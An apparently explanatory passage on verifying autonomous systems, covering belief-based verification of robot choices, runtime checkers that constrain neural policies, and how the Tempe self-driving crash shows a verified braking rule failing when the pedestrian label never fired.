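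Checking every state becomes impractical as the number of objects grows, and a proof about the action model is only as reliable as the model. In a 2013 article on verifying autonomous systems, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster propose proving what a system will choose given its beliefs, since nobody can prove what the real world will do. A robot could be proven never to pick up a needle when it believes the bin is shut, and still pick one up when the bin is shut because it fails to detect a clear plastic lid.

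An engineer can't verify a neural policy by going through a short list of states, because its inputs are camera images and it has billions of parameters. But the engineer can put a simple checker between the network and the motors, such as one that limits the arm's speed near people, and verify the checker. This gives the patient some of the protection of a verified policy without any explanation of what the network was trying to do. To enforce a rule about needles and bins, the checker also needs predicates for needles and bins.

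The Tempe car could have satisfied a verified rule to brake for every pedestrian in its path and still crashed, because pedestrian(object) was never true in its records. A rule to brake for any object in its path wouldn't have depended on that label, but it would not have applied until 1.5 seconds before the impact.
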